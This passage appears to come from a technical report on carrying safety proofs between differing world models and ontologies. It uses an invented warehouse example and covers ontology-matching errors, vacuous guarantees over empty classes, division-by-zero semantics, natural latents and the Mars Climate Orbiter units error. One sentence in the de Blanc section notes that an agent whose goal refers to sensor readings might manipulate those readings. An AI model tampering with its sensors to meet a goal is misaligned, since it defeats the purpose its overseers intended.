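BadgeHolder(x) → not Struck(x)

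If the mapping equates BadgeHolder with Person, the theorem becomes "Person(x) → not Struck(x)", which is what A wants. But the axiom becomes the claim that B's vehicles detect every person within ten metres. A cannot prove this, and it is false of the visiting electrician. The translation is therefore not an interpretation, so A has no proof of the translated theorem.

A complex correspondence works better. If A translates BadgeHolder as "Person that *wears* some Badge", the axiom says that vehicles detect people who wear badges, which A may have good reason to accept. A can then conclude that B's vehicles never strike a person who wears a badge. To extend the conclusion to everyone, A needs one more premise:

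Person(x) → some y has Badge(y) and Wears(x, y)

So the transfer from badge holders to people is valid only if every person in the building wears a badge.

Mathematicians face the same problem when they move theorems between *proof assistants*, programs that help people write and check proofs. Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, translated theorems from the proof assistant HOL Light to another, Rocq. The two programs construct the natural numbers differently, and Rocq's users want theorems about Rocq's own numbers. The translation can replace HOL Light's numbers with Rocq's only after someone has proved in Rocq that Rocq's numbers have the properties that define HOL Light's. Until then, the translated files list those properties as unproved axioms.

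HOL Light's theorems about a type of number use only its defining properties, so a few proofs that Rocq's version of the type has those properties are enough to carry the theorems over. Blanqui and Gontard used this method to move a library of more than 20,000 theorems on subjects such as analysis and topology. The translated proofs take up 91 gigabytes, and Rocq checks them in 21 hours.

This is encouraging because it shows that a proof can still hold after a change of vocabulary, even on a large scale. A would need to establish B's assumptions once, and every theorem in B's certificate would follow. But some of those assumptions concern radios and pedestrians, so A has to support them with measurements.

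*Alignment-based Translations Across Formal Systems Using Interface Theories* (Müller, Rothgang and colleagues, 2017) uses a looser kind of match. The researchers paired symbols from different proof assistants if they were "morally the same", even when their definitions were not logically equivalent. They found several hundred pairs by hand. Each pair goes through an *interface theory*, which contains what people need to use a concept but leaves out how any particular proof assistant defines it. Software can use these pairs to translate statements but not proofs, so someone has to prove each translated statement again. Most ontology mappings are of this looser kind.

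### Safety transfers in one direction

A world model also has dynamics, and two models of the same warehouse usually differ in detail. A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed model allows. To define it, let R(x, y) mean that state y of the simple model represents state x of the detailed one. The simple model is a sound abstraction if:

1. For every starting state x, there is a starting state y with R(x, y).
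2. If R(x, y) and x can lead to x′, then y can lead to some y′ with R(x′, y′).

Dalrymple and colleagues give a version for probabilistic models. They write the second condition as f ; a ⪯ a ; g, where f is the detailed dynamics, g is the simple dynamics and a is the abstraction. The formula means that any result we can get by taking a step and then simplifying, we can also get by simplifying first and then taking a step.

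To transfer a safety proof, the engineer also needs harm to remain visible:

3. If x is harmful and R(x, y), then y is harmful.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the simple model never reaches a harmful state. The first two conditions ensure that the simple model can match any history of the detailed model step by step. If such a history ended in harm, the simple model would also reach a harmful state, which contradicts the proof. The detailed model therefore never reaches a harmful state either.

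A proof that the detailed model is safe does not carry over to the simple model, because the simple model allows extra behaviours that the proof does not cover. If the simple model can reach a harmful state, one of those behaviours may be the cause, so the detailed model may still be safe.

In the earlier braking example, the model that lets people walk at up to 2 metres per second is a sound abstraction of the one with a limit of 1 metre per second, because it allows everything the slower model allows. If the controller braked at 3.5 metres, a verifier could prove it safe in the faster model, since the vehicle and person together cover at most 3 metres before the vehicle stops. That proof would also hold in the slower model. But the original proof, for braking at 2.5 metres in the slower model, does not carry over to the faster one.

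B's model might also be an abstraction of A's. It represents the electrician as an obstacle. The first two conditions hold if obstacles in B's model can move the way people do. The third fails because a collision with the electrician counts as harm in A's model but only as bumping an obstacle in B's.

The direction also matters for individual terms. If no vehicle strikes a BadgeHolder, no vehicle strikes a BadgeHolder on the night shift, so this kind of claim carries over to narrower classes. A claim that someone is present carries over to broader classes. If there is always a BadgeHolder by the emergency stop, there is always a Person there. A specification that uses the same class in both ways needs an exact equivalent for it. Engineers therefore have to know which of two terms is broader, and current matchers are poor at identifying this.

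### The cost of a missing premise

Suppose B has proved that its vehicles never strike a BadgeHolder, and A uses the mapping to conclude that they never strike a Person. In fact, someone without a badge is in the warehouse 2% of the time, and B's vehicles would strike such a person at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour of presence. The added risk is:

0.02 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ strikes per hour

That is one strike in about 5.7 years of continuous running. The risk is twenty times the shared specification's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, even though B's proof has no error.

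More generally, if p is the fraction of time that someone without a badge is present, and r is the strike rate while they are there:

total strike rate ≤ strike rate for badge holders + p × r

B's certificate bounds only the first term, so A has to estimate p and r from its own evidence. If r is 10⁻³, p can be at most 0.1%, or less than nine hours a year, even if badge holders face no risk. If B had proved only that its vehicles strike badge holders at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the bound would leave no allowance for risk to anyone else.

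A p of 2% is easy to miss. An engineer who visited the warehouse at 20 random times would have about a two in three chance of never seeing anyone without a badge. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, the engineer would need about 3,000 random visits without finding an exception. Installing turnstiles that open only for people with badges would be more practical, though A would then need evidence that the turnstiles work.

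### What a merged ontology may add

Another way to use B's work is to merge the two ontologies and accept B's axioms as new assumptions. Logicians have a strict test for whether such an addition changes what A can prove about its own terms. The merged theory is a *conservative extension* of A's if, for every sentence φ in A's vocabulary:

if A's axioms, B's axioms and the mapping together prove φ, then A's axioms alone prove φ

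Definitions of new words usually pass this test. If a merge passes, A can trust that nothing has changed in its own vocabulary. But A also learns nothing about its own terms from B's certificate that it couldn't have proved alone, although using B's proof may save a lot of work. To learn something new from B, A needs a merge that fails the test, and engineers have to decide which of the new conclusions are true.

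Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011), in *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, proposed a narrower rule that the mapping alone, without the other ontology's axioms, should not create new relations between terms of a single ontology. In their example, UMLS, the US collection of medical vocabularies, matches "Joint_structure" in the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT to both "Joint" and "Set_of_joints" in the anatomy ontology FMA. Together, these matches imply that a joint is the same as a set of joints, an equivalence that is not in FMA, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

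A new relation of this kind is a *conservativity violation*. OAEI counts these, along with consistency violations, in the mappings that matchers produce. On the 2025 conference test, with its 21 pairs of ontologies, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report the following results:

| Matcher | Precision | Mappings with a consistency violation | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
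| ALIN | 0.62 | 7 | 107 | 111 |
| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 8 | 136 | 101 |
| Matcha | 0.77 | 9 | 115 | 90 |
| MDMapper | 0.69 | 3 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.68 | 3 | 18 | 97 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A mapping with few consistency violations can still be inaccurate. LogMap has no violations, yet about a quarter of its correspondences are wrong. Matcha has almost the same precision as LogMap but 115 violations. LSMatch does well partly because it proposes few correspondences, and it finds only 41% of the correct ones. On the anatomy test, four of the eleven matchers produced mappings with no violations, all of them versions of LogMap. Matcha, which had the highest F-measure on that test, was not one of the four.

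OAEI warns that some of the conservativity violations may be "false positives", because a relation can be true even if neither ontology implied it alone. Its list of the most frequent violations includes links from "PowerPoint_presentation" to "Document", which seems right, and from "Record_of_attendance" to "City", which can't be right. A program can list the violations for A and B, but someone who knows the warehouse has to judge each one.

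### Guarantees about classes with no members

Consistency violations are more dangerous for safety claims. Many specifications have this form:

for every x: C(x) → not Harmed(x)

If C can't have any members, the statement is trivially true, and a verifier can prove it without analyzing what the vehicles do. The resulting certificate is valid, so any checker will accept it.

For example, suppose A's ontology has the classes Employee and Visitor, with an axiom that nobody is both. A matcher marks each as equivalent to B's BadgeHolder, since both can wear badges. Employee and Visitor are then the same class in the merged ontology, so both must be empty under the axiom. The verifier can now prove that vehicles never strike a visitor, since the merged ontology allows no visitors.

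A simple test is to have the verifier try to prove the opposite, that vehicles strike every visitor. If it can prove both claims, the merged model contains no visitors. An even better test is to have it find an example, such as a permitted state with a visitor two metres from a moving vehicle. If no such state exists, the proof provides no useful information about visitors.

If A's records also name an actual visitor, the merged theory is inconsistent, and a verifier can prove any statement from it, including that nobody is ever harmed. An inconsistency is easier to detect than an empty class because most reasoners check for it.

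Large ontologies produce many empty classes when merged. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues used UMLS correspondences to merge three medical ontologies in pairs: FMA, SNOMED CT and the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI). None had an empty class before merging. The last two columns show the results after an automatic repair.

| Ontologies merged | Correspondences | Empty classes | Correspondences removed | Empty classes after repair |
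|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 5,015 | 570 (19%) | 2 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 9,072 | 16,764 | 4,077 (45%) | 44 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 19,622 | 76,025 | 13,358 (68%) | 0 |

(For FMA and NCI, the paper also mentions more than 15,000 empty classes in its description of the methods, so that count is uncertain.)

In the worst case, about a fifth of all classes in the two ontologies became empty. The correspondences came from UMLS, which domain experts curate, rather than from a matcher working alone. One of the errors concerns lymphokines, proteins that immune cells release. FMA classifies them as proteins. NCI classifies "therapeutic lymphokine" as a pharmacologic substance, and has an axiom that nothing is both a pharmacologic substance and a protein. UMLS treats the two lymphokine terms as synonyms of each other, and does the same with the two protein terms, so the merged ontology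 cannot contain any lymphokines, and a reasoner could use it to prove that no lymphokine has ever harmed a patient.

A shared upper ontology reduces these clashes but doesn't eliminate them. *Towards semantic interoperability* describes a merge of the nine ontologies that were then full members of the OBO Foundry. Of the merged ontology's 207,105 classes, 636 (0.3%) could not have any members, and most of these came from the Gene Ontology. That rate is far below those in the UMLS merges, but a specification that used one of the 636 classes would still be worthless.

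### What automatic repair discards

Tens of thousands of conflicts are too many to resolve by hand, so Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues wrote a program to do it. The program first looks for pairs of correspondences that cannot both be right, and gives each correspondence a confidence value based on how many neighbouring terms in one ontology also match neighbours in the other. It then removes at least one correspondence from every conflict, choosing the set to remove that has the lowest total confidence.

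Using a program to remove mappings can work well. For example, UMLS matches both "Upper_Extremity" and "Arm" in the National Cancer Institute Thesaurus (NCI) to both "Upper_limb" and "Arm" in the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA), which makes four mappings. The program kept "Upper_Extremity" = "Upper_limb" and "Arm" = "Arm", and removed the other two.

The repair program removed more than two thirds of the correspondences between SNOMED CT and NCI, and Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues call it "rather aggressive". They didn't measure how many of the removed correspondences were correct. A company that relies on a repaired mapping may therefore have lost many correct ones, and would need a list of all the removed correspondences to know where its model no longer connects to the other company's.

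Some conflicts remain even if every correspondence is correct. NCI places the visceral pleura, the membrane around the lungs, in the lung, and also has an axiom that such tissue can only be in the thoracic cavity. FMA classifies the lung as material and the thoracic cavity as immaterial, and nothing can be both. The merged ontology therefore implies that the pleura is somewhere both material and immaterial, so the class can have no members. *An Alignment-Based Implementation of a Holistic Ontology Integration Method* describes a similar case, in which a type of joint becomes both a material entity and an anatomical line. To resolve these conflicts, someone has to change one of the ontologies. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues' tool generated 19 possible repairs for FMA and NCI and 372 for FMA and SNOMED CT.

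Repair can also make a safety claim worse. Suppose B's ontology has an axiom that nothing is both an Obstacle and a BadgeHolder, and the mapping contains two correspondences:

- Person = BadgeHolder (confidence 0.9)
- Visitor is narrower than Obstacle (confidence 0.6)

The second correspondence is correct for visitors without badges, because B's vehicles treat them as obstacles. In A's ontology, every Visitor is a Person, so the merged ontology makes every Visitor both a BadgeHolder and an Obstacle, which leaves the Visitor class empty. A repair program removes the correspondence with the lower confidence, which is the correct one. This makes the merged ontology consistent and removes the only sign of the error. Every Visitor still counts as a BadgeHolder, so B's certificate appears to prove that vehicles never strike visitors.

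For safety work, engineers should therefore ask both companies how to resolve any conflict that involves a term in the specification. They can let the program resolve the rest.

### One formula with two meanings

Two organizations can also disagree about a formula that needs no translation at all. Suppose a fire rule for the warehouse requires fewer than 20 people per open exit:

people ÷ openExits < 20

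Lean, a widely used proof assistant, defines any integer divided by zero as zero, according to *Init.Data.Int.DivMod.Basic*. If every exit is blocked, the left side is 0, so the rule counts as satisfied even though nobody can get out.

SMT-LIB, a standard language for automatic solvers, leads to a different answer. *Ints* (Tinelli, 2010), its definition of integer arithmetic, specifies the result of a division only when the divisor is not zero. If the divisor is zero, the solver may choose the result. A solver tests the rule by looking for a counterexample, and it can pick a state with 15 people, no open exits and 15 ÷ 0 = 25, in which the rule fails. Microsoft's solver Z3 also allows division by zero without specifying the result. The 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, an annual competition for solvers, require a solver to report the value it chose if that value affects the answer.

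So an engineer could prove the fire rule in Lean, send the same formula to a colleague who uses an SMT solver, and get a counterexample back. A proof that holds for SMT-LIB's division also holds for Lean's, because it covers every value that division by zero might have, including the zero that Lean uses, but a proof for Lean's division may not hold for SMT-LIB's. As with sound abstraction, a proof carries over from the interpretation that allows more possibilities to the one that allows fewer.

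Both conventions have good reasons. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) argues that x ÷ 0 = 0 is a harmless definition that simplifies many laws of arithmetic, such as (x + y) ÷ z = x ÷ z + y ÷ z. The definition is conservative, so it can't affect any theorem whose statement doesn't mention division. When a theorem does mention division, readers have to remember the special case. It is reasonable to expect this of mathematicians, but a safety inspector who reads the fire rule probably won't know about the special case.

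Leaving the value of x ÷ 0 open also limits what a program can decide. Without division, a program can in principle decide any statement about addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers. *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* (Jovanović, 2026) shows that no program can do this once statements may use SMT-LIB's division. If x ÷ 0 can be anything, a formula can require it to equal x rounded down to a whole number, and can then express problems about whole numbers that no program can decide in general.

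*Semantics of Division for Polynomial Solvers* (2024) notes that in ordinary mathematics, an inequality that involves division by zero is never satisfied. This is the reading the fire rule needs, though the paper adds that logic software can't adopt it. PVS, another proof assistant, comes close in practice, because it makes the engineer prove that the divisor is not zero. Müller and colleagues use division as an example of an imperfect match between proof assistants, which automatic methods have trouble finding. A company that doesn't know which convention its partner uses can avoid the problem by rewriting the rule without division:

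people < 20 × openExits

With no open exits, this fails under every convention, as it should.

Lean's developers changed how Lean rounds integer division, partly for compatibility with SMT-LIB, so −12 ÷ 7 is −2 instead of the −1 that early versions gave. The two languages now agree on integer division except when the divisor is zero. But an unedited specification can have a different meaning in a newer version of Lean.

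Subtraction can cause similar trouble. Lean has separate types for integers and natural numbers, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. If an engineer stores distances as natural numbers, the rule "gap minus stopping distance is at least zero" is always true. SMT-LIB has integers but no separate type for natural numbers, so a tool that passes Lean's problems to solvers converts both types to integers, as *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) explains. A solver may then send back a step that mixes the two types in a way Lean does not accept. Lean reports an error in that case, which is much better than silently accepting the step.

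*Lean-SMT* (2025) goes further and rebuilds the solver's whole proof in Lean, so that Lean's checker can verify it. The tool supports about 200 of the solver's proof rules, or roughly 30%. A could check B's certificates the same way, by rebuilding B's proof in its own system. This would catch mistakes in translating the proof, but it wouldn't reveal that the fire rule ignores blocked exits.

### Translation as part of the modelling language

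If engineers wrote the translation in the same formal language as the models, software could check some of these conditions automatically. *Functorial data migration*, which the mathematician David Spivak developed in the early 2010s, does this for databases. It treats a database's structure as a *category*, in which each table is an object and each column that refers to another table is an arrow. A *functor* from one structure to another sends every table to a table and every arrow to a path of arrows. If two paths in the first structure must always give the same result, their counterparts in the second must too. This is a simple version of the requirement that an interpretation preserve axioms.

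Given a functor from B's structure to A's, software can automatically convert A's data into B's format. It can also convert B's data into A's format in two standard ways, which differ in how they combine records and fill in missing values. Converting A's data into B's format and then into a third company's gives the same result as a single conversion along the combined functor.

In the warehouse, B's database has a table of strikes, with an arrow from each strike to the BadgeHolder involved. A's database also has a table of strikes, with an arrow from each strike to a Person. It has a table of badges too, with an arrow from each badge to its wearer.

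An engineer who maps BadgeHolder to Person gets a valid functor. The software will convert A's data without an error and list the electrician as a BadgeHolder. If the engineer instead maps BadgeHolder to Badge, which seems more accurate, no functor exists. B's arrow from strikes to badge holders would need a path from strikes to badges in A's database, and A has no such path because its arrow runs from badges to people. The gap is real, since some of the people in A's strike records have no badge.

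To get a correct translation, A can define a new table, "strikes on people who wear badges", and map B's strikes to it. B's certificate doesn't cover A's remaining strikes. So the method can expose the error, but only if the engineer attempts the more accurate mapping.

CatColab, an open-source modelling tool from the Topos Institute, applies related ideas to whole models. Users work together in a web browser and choose among several modelling languages, including database structures, Petri nets and diagrams of stocks and flows. Each language has its own mathematical definition within a common framework, so a suitable map between two languages gives a rule for translating models from one to the other. This is close to what ARIA wants from its meta-ontology.

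Writing a translation rule once for a whole language and applying it to every model would save companies a lot of work, but a well-defined translation isn't necessarily a sound abstraction. For example, a standard way to turn a Petri net into differential equations replaces whole people with averages. If a visitor without a badge is in the aisle 2% of the time, the equations contain a constant 0.02 of a visitor. They may predict the average correctly, but they have no state in which a vehicle meets a whole visitor, so a proof about the equations can't rule out that meeting in the original model. Before a certificate for the translated model can be applied to the original, someone has to prove that the translation keeps every harmful behaviour, either once for the pair of languages or separately for each model.

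## When two models are certain to be translatable

So far, engineers have had to find a translation between two models and then check it. Knowing in advance that a translation exists would help. Some researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee one, even between models that separate organizations built without a common standard.

### Same predictions, different variables

The main obstacle is that two models can make the same predictions with different internal variables, an old problem in philosophy. *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) quotes a simple example from *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (Quine, 1975). Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory produces a new version that contradicts the old one but makes the same predictions, because neither word appears in reports of what people observe.

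Quine thought an ordinary person would call this a difference in terminology, and a mapping with two correspondences would undo it. A harder case is a rival theory that makes the same predictions but which no mapping can reconcile with the original. Quine left open whether every theory has such a rival. Johannesson proved that a consistent theory has one if a computer could list its axioms and it postulates infinitely many theoretical entities.

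A small warehouse model may fall outside that class, but a similar problem can still arise. Suppose a slippery floor causes long stopping distances in A's model, while worn tyres cause them in B's. Both models might correctly predict every stopping distance in the logs. But if B's specification bans vehicles with worn tyres from aisle 4, A can't express the ban in its own model, which has no variable for tyre wear.

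Johannesson proves that irreconcilable rival models exist, but not that anyone would build one. In practice, people's concepts often match quite well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word could mean before they hear it.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell asked when this kind of match is guaranteed. Their theorem is about *latent variables*, which a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly.

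Suppose A and B both model how a certain forklift brakes. X₁ is Monday's log of several thousand stops, and X₂ is Tuesday's. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. Both models assign the same probability to every possible pair of logs.
2. In each model, the latent variable Λ *mediates* between the logs. This means that once we know Λ, Monday's log tells us nothing more about Tuesday's:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

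A's latent variable is also *redundant* if either log is enough to determine it:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The forklift's braking strength nearly qualifies. Each log has enough stops to estimate it almost exactly, and the remaining variation is random and differs from day to day.

The theorem states that if A's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of B's latent variable, whatever B's variable may be. The exact case has a short proof. With B's variable fixed at any value, the two logs are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. If each of them then equals some value v with probability p, both equal v with probability p². But the two are always equal, so this probability must also be p. Therefore p = p², which means p is 0 or 1, so A's variable can take only one value once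 B's is fixed.

The guarantee also requires redundancy. B could use Monday's entire log as its latent variable, because a log trivially mediates between itself and anything else. For the guarantee to hold, A's variable must then be a function of Monday's log and, by the same argument, of Tuesday's.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure the same temperature in any large enough chunk of the gas. Once we know it, knowing the exact state of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about those in a distant chunk. Any other model that makes the same predictions and explains why the chunks are related must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if its builders have no word for it. Things that stay the same while everything around them changes are also good candidates, such as the layout of a warehouse's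 shelves, which scans on different days would each reveal.

If every term in A's safety specification is a function of B's variables, B can express the specification in its own model and try to prove it there. But the theorem only establishes that these functions exist. Engineers still have to find them, and they may be too complicated to use in a proof.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

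Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has none. With two sets of observations, the bound is:

uncertainty about A's variable, given B's ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In the worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem, the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

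This result is good for a coin but weak for safety, because rare events have very little entropy. An event that happens 1% of the time has about 0.08 bits, so a model could leave it out and still meet a bound of 0.12. In the earlier warehouse calculation, people without badges could use up the entire risk limit by being present 0.1% of the time. At that rate, their presence has about 0.011 bits of entropy.

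### Models with many concepts

A world model has many latent variables, and most of them affect only some of the observations. *Condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, deals with whole systems of such variables.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The best arrangement minimizes the total amount of text that clerks fetch. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so differential equations should have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects.

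Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal arrangements must approximately correspond to each other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. A perfect arrangement also requires a strong form of redundancy, in which every latent variable can be recovered from any single observation it contributes to.

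The correspondence isn't always one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers two models of a random walk that divide the same period into intervals at different points. A few variables in one model together determine each variable in the other, at least approximately. The same kind of mismatch would arise if A divided the warehouse into aisles and B into ten-metre squares. The translation would then need complex correspondences, which current matchers rarely get right.

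Demski notes that some data have no arrangement that is even close to perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is required. Eisenstat would also like less artificial examples. Condensation is promising, but engineers can't yet apply it to a model of a real building.

### What trained neural networks have in common

Many world models will be neural networks or be derived from them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that increasingly capable networks converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. If this is right, organizations' models might become easier to translate into one another without any effort to standardize them.

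Theory gives only partial support for translating between models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of networks that includes GPT-style language models and ordinary image classifiers. If two of these networks give exactly the same probabilities, their internal representations differ only by a linear transformation, as long as the representations use every available dimension.

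But *nearly* equal probabilities don't guarantee that two models are translatable. Two classifiers can each store every kind of image in its own cluster but arrange the clusters differently, so that "cat" is next to "dog" in one and next to "truck" in the other. As both become more confident, their outputs become almost identical, but the clusters stay where they are. Nielsen and colleagues also found large differences between the representations of real classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In their synthetic experiments, though, wider networks had more similar representations.

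Huh and colleagues' evidence came from captioned images. They compared each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and the overlap grew as the models became more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

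Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are more cautious. They found that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even if the representations are unrelated. Wide representations have higher scores by chance, and deep networks have more layers, so reporting only the best-matching pair of layers gives more chances to find a high score. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that most images had the wrong one, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

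However, the correction may have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models, and that they could predict this drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

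If two networks placed the same concepts near each other, such as forklifts and pallet trucks, that would help a matcher find candidates. But an engineer couldn't use this agreement to determine the boundary of the class Person, which a safety proof requires.

The similarity may also be weakest where it matters most for safety. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found them similar mainly in the layers that process the input. Untrained networks were more alike (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design. World models that predict the results of actions are closest to what a safety proof needs, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

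Two networks can learn the same mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured similarity between networks may partly reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. If two companies train their models in buildings where everyone wears a badge, both models may learn to treat people and badge holders as the same. The models would then be easy to translate into each other, but both would fail to recognize a visiting electrician without a badge as a person.

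### Which safety terms qualify

The natural-latent theorem gives the strongest guarantee, but its first assumption is that both models make the same predictions, and companies A and B may not meet it. In the braking example, the two models predict different walking speeds, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to nondeterministic models of human behaviour, because those assign no probabilities.

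The companies also need observations in common. Demski (2026) points out in *Condensation and relevance* that both natural latents and condensation assume that modellers already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Hu (2025) makes a similar point about experience in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*. A one-line dictionary entry is enough to translate "horse" from English to Chinese, but people who have never encountered horses need a long description. If A's vehicles use cameras and B's detect radio badges, the companies may have to rely on a third source, such as cameras on the warehouse walls.

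Suppose two wall cameras cover aisle 4, and either one is enough to tell whether a person is there. A's variable "a person is in aisle 4" is then redundant. The proof above used only the redundancy of A's variable and the mediation of B's. So if B's model makes the same predictions about the cameras and fully explains why their pictures agree, its variables must determine whether a person, with or without a badge, is in the aisle.

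B's actual model fails this test because it represents both the electrician and a stack of pallets as obstacles. Even when we know there is an obstacle in the aisle, one camera's picture still helps us predict whether the other camera shows a person. A can therefore look for agreement between the cameras that B's variables don't explain. Finding it would show that B's model lacks a relevant variable, even if nobody at A knows how B defines BadgeHolder. But if visitors without badges are rare, A would need a lot of footage.

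Harm is more difficult, partly because some injuries appear in neither camera's pictures. Dalrymple's specification also counts an injury against the AI only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. A log records only what happened with the AI in charge, so two models could match on every log and still differ on which injuries count. Shutting down the vehicles for a month would give the companies an accident rate for comparison, but it wouldn't show whether a particular accident would have happened anyway.

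Acceptable risk fails the conditions for a different reason. The limit of 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour is a decision that no observation of the warehouse determines, so two companies with identical world models could choose different limits. The limit is still easy to translate once the companies agree on what counts as a strike, because it is a number. A term that fails the conditions may therefore have a good translation, but the companies can't know this in advance and have to check.

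### Translating a goal without a guarantee

When a term has no guaranteed translation, engineers can look for the translation that fits best. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a way to do this for a single AI agent that replaces its world model. The agent's goal is a *utility function* that gives each state of the old model a value, so the agent needs a way to value the states of the new one.

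De Blanc's method maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map goes in the other direction. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might represent. A program chooses both maps so that each model simulates the other as accurately as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations.

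In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five squares. The best pair of maps from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors, so the goal carried over as expected. But the middle square of the five-square corridor had no clear counterpart, and the program matched it to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496.

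This did not affect the goal, because the right end is easy to identify. But suppose a safety specification had banned the agent from the old third square. The program matched the new fourth square to it with near certainty, so the ban clearly covers that square. The chance that it also covers the middle square is close to even. A cautious engineer would ban both squares, but the method does not require this. The search also found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small change would improve, so another run could give a different answer.

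An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because the readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent might manipulate them. In the warehouse, a goal of "no badge signal at the point of impact" would carry over unchanged but still fail to protect the electrician.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions. De Blanc leaves open how to handle different sensors, time steps of different lengths and continuous models. A and B would probably face all three problems. Their sensors differ, for example, because only B's vehicles can detect the radio badges.

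## Failures at the boundary between models

The two warehouse companies are invented, but real organizations have been connecting systems with different models for decades. Official reports describe three failures in enough detail to show what each side's model contained and what crossed the *boundary*, the place where systems described by different models exchange data, claims or physical effects. We can't use famous failures to estimate how common mismatches between models are, because nobody investigates the boundaries that work. But these cases show how competent people can miss a mismatch.

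### A thruster file in the wrong units

Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite, reached Mars on 23 September 1999 and flew too low to survive. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file that passed between the two teams.

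The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar array caused the wheels to build up momentum, and small thrusters had to fire to remove that momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used in their trajectory model.

The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' model treated each push as less than a quarter of its real size. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

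The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 km. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive as low as 80 km. With the units corrected, the navigators later calculated that it had passed at 57 km.

JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the laboratory's director calling this a "simple error". It survived for months because the checks that would have caught it were missing or came to nothing:

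- The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.
- For the first four months, the file had format errors and wrong orientation data, so the navigators couldn't use it. Engineers found and fixed those faults. A number in the wrong unit is still a valid number, so it caused no error message.
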